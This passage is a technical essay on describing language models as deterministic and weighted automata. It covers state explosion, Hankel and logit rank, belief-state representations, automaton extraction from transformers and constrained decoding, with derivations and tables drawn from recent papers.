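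If all 40 features start switched off, the formula after r tokens is "at most r features are on". The program can store this formula as a chart of yes/no questions that goes through the features one at a time and counts how many are on. The chart never needs more than 420 questions, even when it covers 6 × 10¹¹ states, and the formula stops changing after 40 rounds.

But the formulas can explode too. Suppose the program has to represent all the states in which the first 20 features match the last 20, and it stores the formula as a chart of questions about the features. If the question about each feature is followed by the question about the feature it must match, the chart needs 60 questions. If the questions about the first 20 features all come before the others, it needs about 3 million, because each combination of the first 20 answers needs its own branch. The program can choose the better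 order here, but for some systems no order keeps the chart small.

A language model's weights are already a short description of a huge automaton. GPT-2 Small's weights take up about half a gigabyte, while its smallest exact deterministic automaton would have about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ states. An extracted description is useful only if it is easier to search or read than the weights.

### How much larger than a transformer an automaton can be

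In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) prove that the smallest automaton equivalent to a transformer can be doubly exponentially larger than the transformer. Their transformers accept or reject strings of any length and use hard attention, in which each position copies information from the single position with the highest score. The proof constructs small transformers whose shortest accepted string is extremely long.

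1. A small transformer can check that a string counts upwards in binary, as in "0000#0001#0010#" and so on. Each # looks up the previous # and checks that the number has increased by one.
2. These numbers can serve as addresses for the cells of a table, which the string spells out row by row. Attention can find the most recent cell with the same address, so the transformer can compare each cell with the one above it.
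3. With this check, the transformer can require the rows to record a computation that counts through every binary number with 2ⁿ digits. The shortest string it accepts then has at least 2 to the power of 2ⁿ symbols, although the size of the transformer grows only as a power of n.
4. The shortest string that a finite automaton accepts never takes it through the same state twice, so the automaton has more states than that string has symbols.

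For n = 10, the automaton needs more than 2¹⁰²⁴ states, or about 10³⁰⁸. Bergsträßer and colleagues also prove that the gap is at most doubly exponential. A recurrent network that stores D numbers of k bits each is an automaton with at most 2ᵏᴰ states, which is a single exponential. A recurrent network for these strings must therefore be exponentially larger than the transformer.

Short descriptions are harder to analyse. A computer can quickly check whether a deterministic automaton accepts any string, or whether two of them accept the same strings. For these transformers, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that both problems are EXPSPACE-complete, so any general method needs exponential memory in the worst case. Converting the transformer to an automaton makes both problems easy, but the automaton may be too large to write down. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest trying symbolic methods anyway,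 and looking for kinds of transformer that cannot encode such large counters.

The result is less relevant to actual language models than one might conclude from the numbers. The strings in the proof are far longer than any context window, and a model with a bounded window never needs more states than it has possible contexts. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open whether the same gap exists for softmax attention, which language models use. They also say the evidence is mixed on whether training can find such compact transformers.

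### Weighted automata

A weighted automaton compresses the list of states in a different way. It keeps a vector of numbers and multiplies it by one matrix for each token it reads. To get the value of a string w₁w₂…wₙ, such as its probability, it finishes by multiplying the result by a fixed vector:

f(w₁w₂…wₙ) = α A(w₁) A(w₂) … A(wₙ) β.

Here α is the starting vector, A(w) is the matrix for token w, and β is the final vector. The number of states is the length of α. A hidden Markov model is a special case in which all the entries are probabilities, but a weighted automaton can also have negative entries.

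The Hankel matrix of f gives the exact number of states required. It has a row for every possible beginning p of a string and a column for every possible ending s, and the entry is the value of the two joined together:

H[p, s] = f(ps).

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rows from which we can build all the others by adding multiples of them. The number of states in the smallest weighted automaton for f equals the rank of H, a theorem that Agarwal and colleagues trace to Schützenberger (1961). If the rank is infinite, no weighted automaton computes f.

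For one half of the proof, suppose an automaton has d states. After reading p, it has a vector of d numbers, and every entry in p's row of H is a fixed linear function of that vector, so the rank of H is at most d. For the other half, suppose the rank is d and choose d beginnings whose rows span all the others. Adding a token to one of these beginnings gives a row that is also a linear combination of the chosen rows, and the coefficients of these combinations form the token's matrix.

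A deterministic automaton needs a separate state for each distinct set of predictions, while a weighted automaton needs only enough states to express those predictions as combinations. The simple nonunifilar source therefore needs infinitely many states as a deterministic automaton but only two as a weighted one, because every prediction is a mixture of the predictions for hidden states A and B.

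The saving depends on how much later text reveals about earlier text. Suppose a text sets 40 independent features, each equally likely to be on or off, and then reveals m of them, chosen at random. The table shows how many states each kind of automaton needs just before the m features are revealed.

| Features revealed later | Bits carried | Deterministic automaton | Weighted automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
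| 1 | 1 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 41 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 821 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 760,099 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 6.2 × 10¹¹ |
| 40 | 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.1 × 10¹² |

If later text reveals only one feature, 40 numbers for the features and one constant are enough. If it reveals two, the probability of a pair of answers depends on products of features, so the automaton needs another 780 numbers, one for each pair of features. The advantage disappears as later text reveals more features.

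### Recall needs as many states as before

The earlier information bound also applies to weighted automata, but it needs a different proof because the weights can be negative and so can't be probabilities of hidden states. Let P(x, y) be the probability of past x followed by future y, and let p(x) and q(y) be the marginal probabilities of x and y. For an automaton with N states, the matrix of P(x, y) values has rank at most N, for the same reason that the Hankel matrix does.

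1. Divide each entry by the square root of p(x)q(y). This only rescales rows and columns, so the rank stays the same.
2. Every matrix has a list of non-negative numbers called singular values. As many of them are above zero as the rank, and their squares add up to the sum of the squared entries. In the rescaled matrix, no singular value exceeds 1. The sum of P(x, y)²/(p(x)q(y)) over all entries is therefore at most N.
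3. The past-future information is the average of log₂ [P(x, y)/(p(x)q(y))]. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, and the average of the ratio in the brackets is the sum in step 2.

The past-future information is therefore at most log₂ N bits, just as for the other automata. (Statisticians write the sum in step 2 as 1 + χ², where χ² measures how far the past and the future are from being independent.)

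If two parts of a 1,000-token text share 700 bits, an exact weighted automaton needs at least 10²¹⁰ states. When a text repeats 20 arbitrary tokens verbatim, the matrix of passages and their repetitions has non-zero entries only on its diagonal. Its rank is the number of possible passages, about 10⁹⁴, so weights don't reduce the number of states needed. Weights can make a finite model exact in cases like the two-state source, but they don't make a small automaton feasible for text that depends on detailed recall.

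### Converting an attention layer

Agarwal and colleagues propose converting transformers to weighted automata. They first rewrite an attention layer as a recurrent network. They then evaluate this network on many strings to fill in part of its Hankel matrix, and approximate that part with a low-rank matrix.

The recurrent network reads the context from left to right and keeps two running totals, the sum of the attention weights and the sum of the stored values multiplied by those weights. The layer's output is the second total divided by the first. The attention weights depend on the query, a vector that the layer computes from the newest token. Each new token changes the query, so the network has to recalculate both totals from the beginning of the context. An automaton therefore could not carry the totals from one token to the next as its state.

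This problem has a simple solution for the single layer that Agarwal and colleagues define. The layer receives no information about token positions, so its output depends only on the newest token and on how often each token has occurred. A vector of counts would be a valid state. But such a layer gives the same output after "Ann saw Bob leave" as after "Bob saw Ann leave". In a transformer with several layers, the queries in later layers depend on the whole context, so counts are no longer enough.

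The second step needs an entry for every pairing of a beginning and an ending, each up to θ tokens long, or about |V|²ᶿ entries for a vocabulary of |V| tokens. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a θ of 10, that is about 10⁹⁴ entries. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge they have not implemented the method on real transformers. They also describe a statistical test of whether a model's output matches a known weighted automaton, but the number of sampled texts the test needs grows almost as fast as the number of possible texts.

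Even very simple attention can produce a Hankel matrix of infinite rank. Suppose a layer attends equally to every token and outputs the share of tokens that are a's. After one a and n b's, its output is 1/(n + 1). If row i stands for an a followed by i b's, and column j for another j b's, the entry is 1/(i + j + 1). This is the Hilbert matrix. Its rank equals its size at every size, so no weighted automaton computes the share exactly. But when i and j go from 0 to 9, a matrix of rank 5 matches every entry to within 0.000005. A function with infinite rank can therefore have an excellent small approximation, but whether a language model has one needs to be measured.

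### Low rank in the logits

A weighted automaton needs far fewer states for recall if it computes the logarithm of the probability. If a text repeats 40 independent bits, the probability of the whole repetition is a product of 40 factors, which is why the weighted automaton needs a state for every combination of bits. The logarithm of that probability is a sum of 40 terms, each of which depends on one bit.

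Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, study what they call the extended logit matrix. It has a row for every history h and a column for every pair of a future f and a token z. Each entry is the logit of z after h followed by f, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. Each row describes how the model would respond to every continuation of one history. If the matrix has rank d, then d numbers per history are enough to calculate all these responses with linear formulas.

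They measured samples of this matrix for OLMo-1b, OLMo-7b, Llama-1b, Mamba-1.4b and Gemma-1b. The text came from Wikipedia, scientific papers, computer code, mathematics and web pages. The largest samples had about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, with histories of 50 to 200 characters. For each future, they kept only the 50 tokens to which the model assigned the highest probability after it, which still gave about 5 billion entries. Keeping 200 tokens, or 50 random ones, gave similar results on smaller samples.

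The singular values fell roughly as a power law, with the i-th proportional to

i⁻ᵅ.

α was about 0.536 for OLMo-7b and also slightly above 0.5 for most of the other trained models. It was about 0.374 for an untrained copy of OLMo-1b.

The best approximation of rank r keeps the r largest singular values, so its squared error is the sum of the squares of the rest. The square of the ith singular value is proportional to i⁻²ᵅ, and the sum of these squares over all i is finite only if α is greater than 0.5. If α is above 0.5, then for any given relative error some fixed rank is enough, even when the matrix has a row for every possible context. If α is below 0.5, the required rank grows in proportion to the size of the matrix, which is exponential in the length of the text.

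This pattern is neither a general property of large matrices nor a consequence of the model's design. The singular values of a matrix of independent random numbers are all of similar size. The logits for one next token have low rank in any transformer whose final hidden vector has few dimensions, but Golowich and colleagues show that this places no useful limit on the rank for longer continuations. In OLMo-1b, the pattern appeared early in training.

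They also tested whether relationships between rows held beyond the columns they had measured. They approximated the row of a Wikipedia passage as a weighted sum of the rows of 40,000 other passages, then generated 15 new tokens by combining the model's logits after those passages with the same weights. Across 250 such texts, the combined predictions were closer to the full model's predictions than were those of a version given only the last five tokens.

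### A vector that can copy

The theorem about Hankel matrices has an exact counterpart for input-switched affine networks. Such a network updates a vector with one matrix per token, as a weighted automaton does, but uses the vector to calculate logits instead of probabilities. Golowich and colleagues prove that a network whose vector has d numbers can reproduce a language model over texts of a fixed length if and only if the extended logit matrix has rank at most d at every division between history and future. In their version, the matrices may depend on the position in the text as well as the token. Using the same matrices at every position can require multiplying the vector's length by the number of tokens in the text.

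These networks can copy n random bits with a vector of n + 1 numbers. The first n numbers store the bits as they appear, and the last is always 1. To repeat bit j, the network gives the token 1 a logit of C times the stored bit and the token 0 a logit of C/2. The correct token's logit is then higher by C/2, whether the bit is 0 or 1. With C equal to 20, the network repeats a bit correctly with probability 0.99995, and all 40 bits with probability 0.998. Increasing C brings these probabilities as close to 1 as desired. For 40 bits, the network uses a vector of 41 numbers, while a weighted automaton needs 1.1 × 10¹² states.

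The underlying number of states has not fallen, because each of the 2⁴⁰ combinations still gives the vector a different value. The network's description isn't necessarily small either. With a vector of 500 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its matrices would contain 1.25 × 10¹⁰ numbers, more than OLMo-7b has parameters. A reader would also see a vector of unlabelled numbers instead of a list of states.

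### How far the measurements reach

An exponent of 0.536 guarantees that a fixed rank is enough for any given error, but that rank can be enormous. The relative error falls with the rank r as r^(0.5 − α), which here is r^(−0.036). If the power law continued exactly, halving the error would take a rank about 230 million times as large. The exponent is also only slightly above the threshold of 0.5. Golowich and colleagues found that it tended to drop slightly as they enlarged their samples, and a drop of 0.036 would remove the guarantee. They expect the power law to persist because the exponent barely changed between samples of different sizes, but no sample can include more than a tiny fraction of all contexts.

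A more serious limitation for the question of recall is that the experiment paired histories with futures from different documents, so a typical context is the beginning of one passage followed by part of an unrelated one. Few of these futures would require recalling a name or number from the history. The copying construction shows that recall is compatible with low rank in principle, but the experiment cannot show how many dimensions a trained model uses for recall, because recall has little effect on the matrix.

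In a follow-up paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), Golowich, Liu and Shetty defined approximate rank by the average error over histories and futures that the model itself generates. They measured this error for OLMo2-1b with 4,000 histories and 4,000 futures of up to 20 tokens. The error fell roughly as the rank to the power of −0.1, so reducing it tenfold would require a rank ten billion times as large.

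The follow-up's main result is an algorithm that can learn any model of approximately low logit rank by querying its logits after chosen contexts. Its computation grows only as a power of the rank, the vocabulary size and the text length. However, the theorem holds only if the error falls much faster with rank than it did for OLMo2-1b. The follow-up also demonstrates a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a very small model of children's stories. The resulting model, with a rank of 4,000, generated a story in which a baby bear "still soundly looked down the newspaper". The text is recognisably a story, but the method is still far from producing a faithful copy of a modern language model.

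### Finding the parts of a vector state

A vector would be easier to interpret if it had separate parts, each with its own meaning. The best evidence that transformers organise their vectors this way comes from artificial data with known hidden states.

A belief state is the list of probabilities that an observer gives to a hidden Markov model's hidden states. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports an experiment with Mess3, a hidden Markov model with three hidden states. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, two numbers describe each belief state, and the possible belief states form a fractal in the plane. The researchers trained a transformer to predict Mess3's output and recorded its internal vectors. They found a flat two-dimensional slice of these vectors in which the points closely reproduced the fractal. The match improved as the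 transformer's predictions improved. The transformer can therefore use two coordinates to represent points that would each need a separate state in an exact deterministic automaton.

But if a source has many independent parts, a single list of probabilities also explodes, because it needs an entry for every combination of hidden states. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers avoid this. They ran five small sources side by side, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, and merged the five outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432. Nothing in the tokens indicated that there were five sources. A joint belief state varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate belief states vary in 2 each, for a total of 10.

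The transformer had 120 numbers in each internal vector. After training, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in these vectors, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. A larger network with 480 numbers per vector, enough for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results, so the networks had learned the smaller representation even when the joint one would have fit.

Keeping a separate belief about each source loses no information as long as the sources remain independent once the tokens are known. Text often breaks this condition. Suppose a detective story establishes that exactly one of two suspects is guilty, and each is guilty with probability one half. A reader who records only these two probabilities will not realise that if one suspect is innocent, the other must be guilty. Shai and colleagues found that when they introduced dependencies of this general kind,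 transformers still learned separate beliefs first, at some loss of accuracy, and added further dimensions only gradually as training continued.

The parts can also influence one another. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers on the exchanges between two small automata, each of which reacts to the other's output. If both automata have three states and the output that passes back to the first has three possible values, a joint belief state needs 26 dimensions, while separate ones need 10 in total. A linear formula recovered both automata's belief states from the transformer's vectors almost perfectly. The researchers then replaced the part of the vectors for one automaton with the corresponding part from a different sequence. This moved the transformer's predictions about 98% of the way to what the new combination of beliefs implied, so the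 transformer was using the separate parts. The replacement did not work well for some of the pairs they tried.

Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any process with two streams of output can be split into two interacting automata, but the split does not always produce a smaller model. They also found that merging some of the output symbols, so that the transformer received less detailed data, could destroy the separation and make the transformer use more dimensions. This is a reason for caution about natural text, which leaves out most of what happens in the situations it describes. All of these experiments used small transformers and artificial sources with known parts. For a real language model, researchers would first have to discover the parts, and there may be very many.

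## When does a small automaton describe part of a model's behaviour?

Someone who wants to know one thing about a language model may not need to find all of its parts. The state-explosion objection is about a single automaton that describes the whole model, so one reply is to build an automaton that covers only certain inputs or outputs, or that tracks a single property.

All of these reduce the number of states for the same reason. Two contexts need separate states only if some continuation leads to different predictions, so ignoring a continuation may allow some contexts to merge. In the earlier story, four yes/no features (an open quotation, the tense, the spelling and Alex's sex) require 16 states.

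- If every input is an American story in the past tense, two of the features never vary, which leaves four states.
- If the only permitted continuations are "Alex hurt himself" and "Alex hurt herself", only Alex's sex affects the predictions, so the 16 contexts fall into two classes.
- If we only want to know whether a quotation is open, two states are enough, because the other three features never affect the answer.

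A narrow yes/no question can still require a huge automaton. To check whether the phone number at the end of a text matches the one at the beginning, an automaton needs at least 10¹⁰ states, one for each possible ten-digit number. Two beginnings can share a state only if they lead to the same answer whatever text follows, so the saving depends on how many beginnings meet that condition.

### Transformers trained on one small language

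The clearest results on restricted inputs come from transformers trained on a single regular language, a set of strings that some finite automaton can recognise. In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) trained one-layer transformers on seven regular languages of 0s and 1s. After each symbol, the transformer had to predict the state of the language's automaton. They extracted a Moore machine, a deterministic automaton with an output label for each state, from each transformer.

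They used a query-based algorithm like those described earlier, but checked its proposed machine for errors using the network's internal vectors. Their program divides the transformer's last vectors into regions and treats each region as a state of a rough automaton. It compares this automaton with the proposed machine, starting with the shortest strings. Where the two conflict, the program corrects either the machine or the division into regions.

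The training strings were 32 symbols long and the test strings were 100. The table shows results for the last ten positions of the test strings, averaged over three runs. In the walking languages, the two symbols move a walker left or right along a row of squares, and the walker cannot move past either end.

| Language | States in the correct automaton | Transformer's accuracy | Machine's agreement with the transformer | Runs that gave the correct automaton |
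|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1s | 2 | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Starts with 1 | 3 | 65% | 65% | 2 of 3 |
| Walk on two squares | 2 | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Walk on three squares | 3 | 95% | 95% | 3 of 3 |
| Brackets up to one deep | 3 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 3 of 3 |
| Brackets up to two deep | 4 | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Odd number of 1s | 2 | 46% | 50% | 2 of 3 |

The successful extractions took at most 0.3 seconds. However, an automaton can be correct for the language and still describe the transformer poorly. On three squares, every run produced the correct automaton, but near the end of long strings the transformer's output differed from the automaton's 5% of the time. On the language of strings with an odd number of 1s, two runs produced the correct automaton even though the transformer did no better than guessing on long strings. The search for errors had presumably covered only strings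 short enough for the transformer to get right. The automaton therefore describes the transformer only within a certain range of string lengths.

Two of the 21 runs reached the 30-second time limit and returned a large automaton. Adriaensen and Maene attribute this to the learning algorithm's intolerance of noise. When a transformer has not learned a simple rule, the algorithm keeps adding states to account for the transformer's irregular answers.

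They also found a failure that a common accuracy measure can miss. Many languages have a garbage state, from which no continuation can bring the string back into the language. In the language of only 1s, a single 0 leads to this state. When they trained transformers only on strings in the language, the training data had no examples of what follows such a mistake. The machines they extracted for three of the languages had no garbage state. For the language of only 1s, the machine agreed with the transformer at all of the last ten positions, where the transformer was always wrong.

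When a transformer predicts which symbols may come next, sequence accuracy can miss differences that appear only after an error. This measure counts a string as rejected once the transformer marks any of its symbols as invalid, and ignores all later predictions. A walk on two squares can therefore get a perfect score on brackets nested up to one deep, even though it differs from the bracket automaton after two opening brackets in a row. At that point the bracket automaton enters a garbage state it never leaves, while the walker stays on the same square and carries on.

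In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) trained BERT, a transformer that can classify whole strings, on 16 regular languages. They then trained a recurrent network to imitate BERT's labels and final vectors, and extracted an automaton from that network rather than directly from BERT. BERT learned 11 of the languages, and for these the automata gave the same label as BERT on 95–100% of strings. For four of the other five, agreement was 69–76%.

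Two languages of binary numbers show the difference. Whether a number is divisible by 4 depends only on its last two binary digits. BERT learned this language perfectly, and the automaton extracted from BERT always agreed with it. Divisibility by 3 depends on all the digits, though an automaton needs only three states for it, one for each remainder. BERT labelled about half the strings in this language correctly. The extracted automaton had about 30 states and agreed with BERT on only 69% of strings.

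Zhang and colleagues interpret the extra states as a sign that BERT memorises particular patterns instead of learning the rule. That may be right, but the recurrent network could have introduced some of the states. Adriaensen and Maene similarly object that an automaton extracted this way reflects the recurrent network's states, not the transformer's. It is also hard to explain why, for strings with an odd number of 1s, the recurrent network agreed with BERT about 50% of the time, while the automaton extracted from it agreed with BERT 99.6% of the time.

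Extraction from recurrent networks had worked well before this. In 2019, Weiss and colleagues recovered the exact structure of every Tomita language, a standard set of small test languages, in about a minute per network. But simple counts of short sequences were highly competitive on many of the languages they tested.

Each of these networks learned only one small language. The results show that extraction can find a small automaton when a network has learned a task that needs few states, but not how many states a general language model would need for the same strings.

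### Inputs outside the domain

An automaton that matches a model on every input in its domain can still be very misleading about the model. *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) demonstrates this with a transformer trained to recognise balanced brackets. An ordinary finite automaton can't handle unlimited nesting, so the paper uses a tree automaton, which reads the string as a tree. Each opening bracket branches into its contents on one side and its matching closing bracket on the other. Because the tree already records which brackets match, the automaton can be very small.

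An earlier method runs the network only on balanced strings and records all others as rejected. When da Silva and Yovine applied it to the transformer, they got a tree automaton with two states, from which they derived exactly the grammar of balanced brackets. They then changed the method to run the transformer on unbalanced strings too, and the automaton grew to 53 states. In 9,535 of 12,001 queries, the transformer accepted an unbalanced string. Some of these strings had too many opening brackets and others had too many closing ones.

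The grammars from the two automata gave the same answers on the sampled balanced strings. The two-state automaton was therefore accurate within its domain, but it would have been wrong to conclude from it that the transformer could distinguish balanced from unbalanced strings.

Neither number from the larger test is a good measure of the transformer as a whole. The queries came from the learning algorithm's search, so the 79% acceptance rate doesn't measure how often the transformer accepts unbalanced strings in general. The 53 states also partly reflect the method. When da Silva and Yovine tried it on a program that accepts every string, which an ordinary one-state automaton describes perfectly, they got a tree automaton with 21 states. Several trees can spell the same balanced string, and the method rejects all but one of them, so the automaton needs extra states to recognise the duplicates.

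As a check, they ran both versions of the method on 15 languages whose automata reject all unbalanced strings. None of 24,228 queries found an accepted unbalanced string, and the two versions produced the same automata. Testing outside the domain thus required extra queries but added states only when there were accepted unbalanced strings to find.

### Restricting what the model can output

A program can also use an automaton to limit a model's output during generation. At each step, the automaton specifies which tokens may come next. The program sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

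*Analyzing Constrained LLM Through PDFA-Learning* (Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) adapts the definition of equivalent contexts to this situation by ignoring continuations with zero probability, such as those the guide forbids. The new definition still sorts contexts into non-overlapping classes, because two contexts with the same constrained distribution also permit the same next tokens.

They used it to learn automata from GPT-2, in one case for completions that name a profession and in another for strings of digits. In some tests the fit was not good. They do not report how many states these automata had, but we can calculate upper bounds for simple constraints of this kind.

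Suppose the prompt is either "The man worked as a" or "The woman worked as a", and the model must add one of ten one-token professions and then stop. The two prompts need separate states if the model assigns the professions different probabilities after each. All 20 completed sentences can share a third state, because only the end of the text can follow them. If the model could keep writing, the sentences would need different states, since the text could go on to describe what a nurse or a carpenter did that day.

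For numbers of a fixed length, the automaton may need a state for every possible beginning, plus one for finished numbers. That makes 1 + 10 + 100 + 1 = 112 states for three digits and about 1.1 billion for ten. The vocabulary is tiny in both cases, so a small vocabulary doesn't guarantee a small automaton. The automaton stays small for longer numbers only if many beginnings lead to the same predictions, or to predictions close enough to merge within a tolerance.

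The automaton also describes the constrained model, which can differ greatly from the model itself. If GPT-2 gives "doctor" a probability of 0.0003 and "nurse" 0.0001, and the guide permits only these two words, the automaton shows probabilities of 75% and 25%. These figures do show a preference, but the unconstrained model would almost never produce either word there. The preference could also change if the same sentence came at the end of a story set in a hospital, because the model's input would be different.

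### Automata written from a specification

Engineers routinely use automata with hundreds or thousands of states to control the format of a language model's output. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) reports the sizes of several thousand such automata. In two of the paper's tasks, the model has to call a function by writing a request that another program can run. The requests are in JSON, a standard format for structured data.

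| Task | Number of automata | Median states | Maximum states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls in JSON, xLAM dataset | 1,000 | 154 | 1,400 |
| Function calls in JSON, BFCL Live dataset | 1,351 | 385 | 2,459 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 993 | 47 | 77 |
| Four-by-four Sudoku | 900 | 21 | 21 |
| Database queries | 20 | 8,796 | 19,509 |

These automata come from a written specification, such as a list of a function's arguments and their permitted values, rather than from a model. They define which outputs are valid but not which valid output a model will produce, so their sizes measure the complexity of the format, not of the model's behaviour.

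Even a specification can make the number of states explode. The automata for database queries are nondeterministic (a state and a token can lead to several next states) because the deterministic versions would be exponentially larger. The Sudoku automaton checks only the layout and the digits already filled in. Dang and Ermon say that checking whether the digits in each row, column and box are all different would also take an exponentially larger automaton. That would still be manageable for a four-by-four grid, because there are only 288 valid grids and an automaton that spells out each one needs fewer than 6,000 states. For an ordinary nine-by-nine grid, the first row alone can be in any of 362,880 orders, and each needs its own state because it rules out different digits in the columns below.

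Unlike an extracted automaton, one imposed on a model does not need to be faithful to the model. The program enforces it at every step, so the output is valid whatever the prompt. This worst-case guarantee covers only what the specification can express. With the function-call automata in place, the diffusion model Dream-7B produced a valid request every time on BFCL Live, but only 71.5% of its requests were correct. In one example from the dataset, a user asked for an air conditioner to be set to cool mode. The model's request set the fan to high, which the format permits, but the reference answer set it to medium.

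### Features that resemble states

Some small automata describe a few components inside a network. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) gives examples from a one-layer transformer. The researchers trained a second network to split the transformer's internal activity into features, many of which are active on one recognisable kind of text. Some features make certain tokens more likely, and those tokens activate another feature. For example, two features together produce names such as MAX_FILE_SIZE: one makes pieces of capitalised words more likely, and the other makes underscores more likely.

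We can draw this pair as a two-state automaton, with the generated tokens as the transitions between states. The diagram is easy to read because it leaves out almost everything else. It shows that a capitalised word is likely to come next, but the choice of word depends on the rest of the context. Many other features are active on the same token. A feature is not a full state because it does not determine the next-token distribution by itself.

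The text can also depart from the diagram. If each new token has a 99% chance of being covered by the diagram, all of the first 100 tokens will be covered only 37% of the time. Once the text departs, the diagram can't be used to predict what comes next or when the text will return.

### Combining small automata

If one small automaton covers one kind of text, a collection of them might cover most of what a model does. The total number of states depends on how the kinds of text fit together. Suppose emails and JSON can each be described by an automaton with 20 states. If every text is either all email or all JSON, 40 states are enough, plus a few to recognise which kind it is. But an email can contain a block of JSON and then continue. While the combined automaton reads the block, it also has to keep track of where the email stopped, which takes 20 × 20 = 400 states in addition to the 20 for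 the email.

When properties are independent, their state counts multiply, so a single deterministic automaton that replaces ten 20-state automata, one for each property, can need 20¹⁰ states, or about 10¹³. If each question concerns only one property, we can run the ten small automata side by side instead of building the large one.

Predicting the next token usually requires several properties at once, so the separate automata need a rule for combining their states. The simplest rule gives each state a list of logits and adds the lists for the ten current states. This works if each property's effect on a token's logit doesn't depend on the other properties. Otherwise the rule must be more complicated, and in the worst case it is a table with an entry for each of the 10¹³ combinations of states.

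Recalling a phone number falls between these extremes. Ten automata can each store one digit, and an eleventh can track how many digits the text has repeated so far. Adding up fixed lists of logits fails, because a stored digit should affect the prediction only when its turn comes. But a short rule that outputs the digit stored by the automaton whose turn it is is enough. The eleven automata have little more than 100 states in total, and they replace a single automaton with more than 10¹⁰. The system resembles the factored representations that researchers found in small transformers, and it is much closer to a computer program with ten memory cells than to a state diagram.

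Keeping the automata separate makes the system small enough to store and read, but verifying it can still require searching the combinations of their states. Suppose someone wants to prove that a model never repeats a particular confidential number from its context. Checking the ten automata that each store one digit cannot prove this if they are checked one at a time, because a single digit is harmless by itself.
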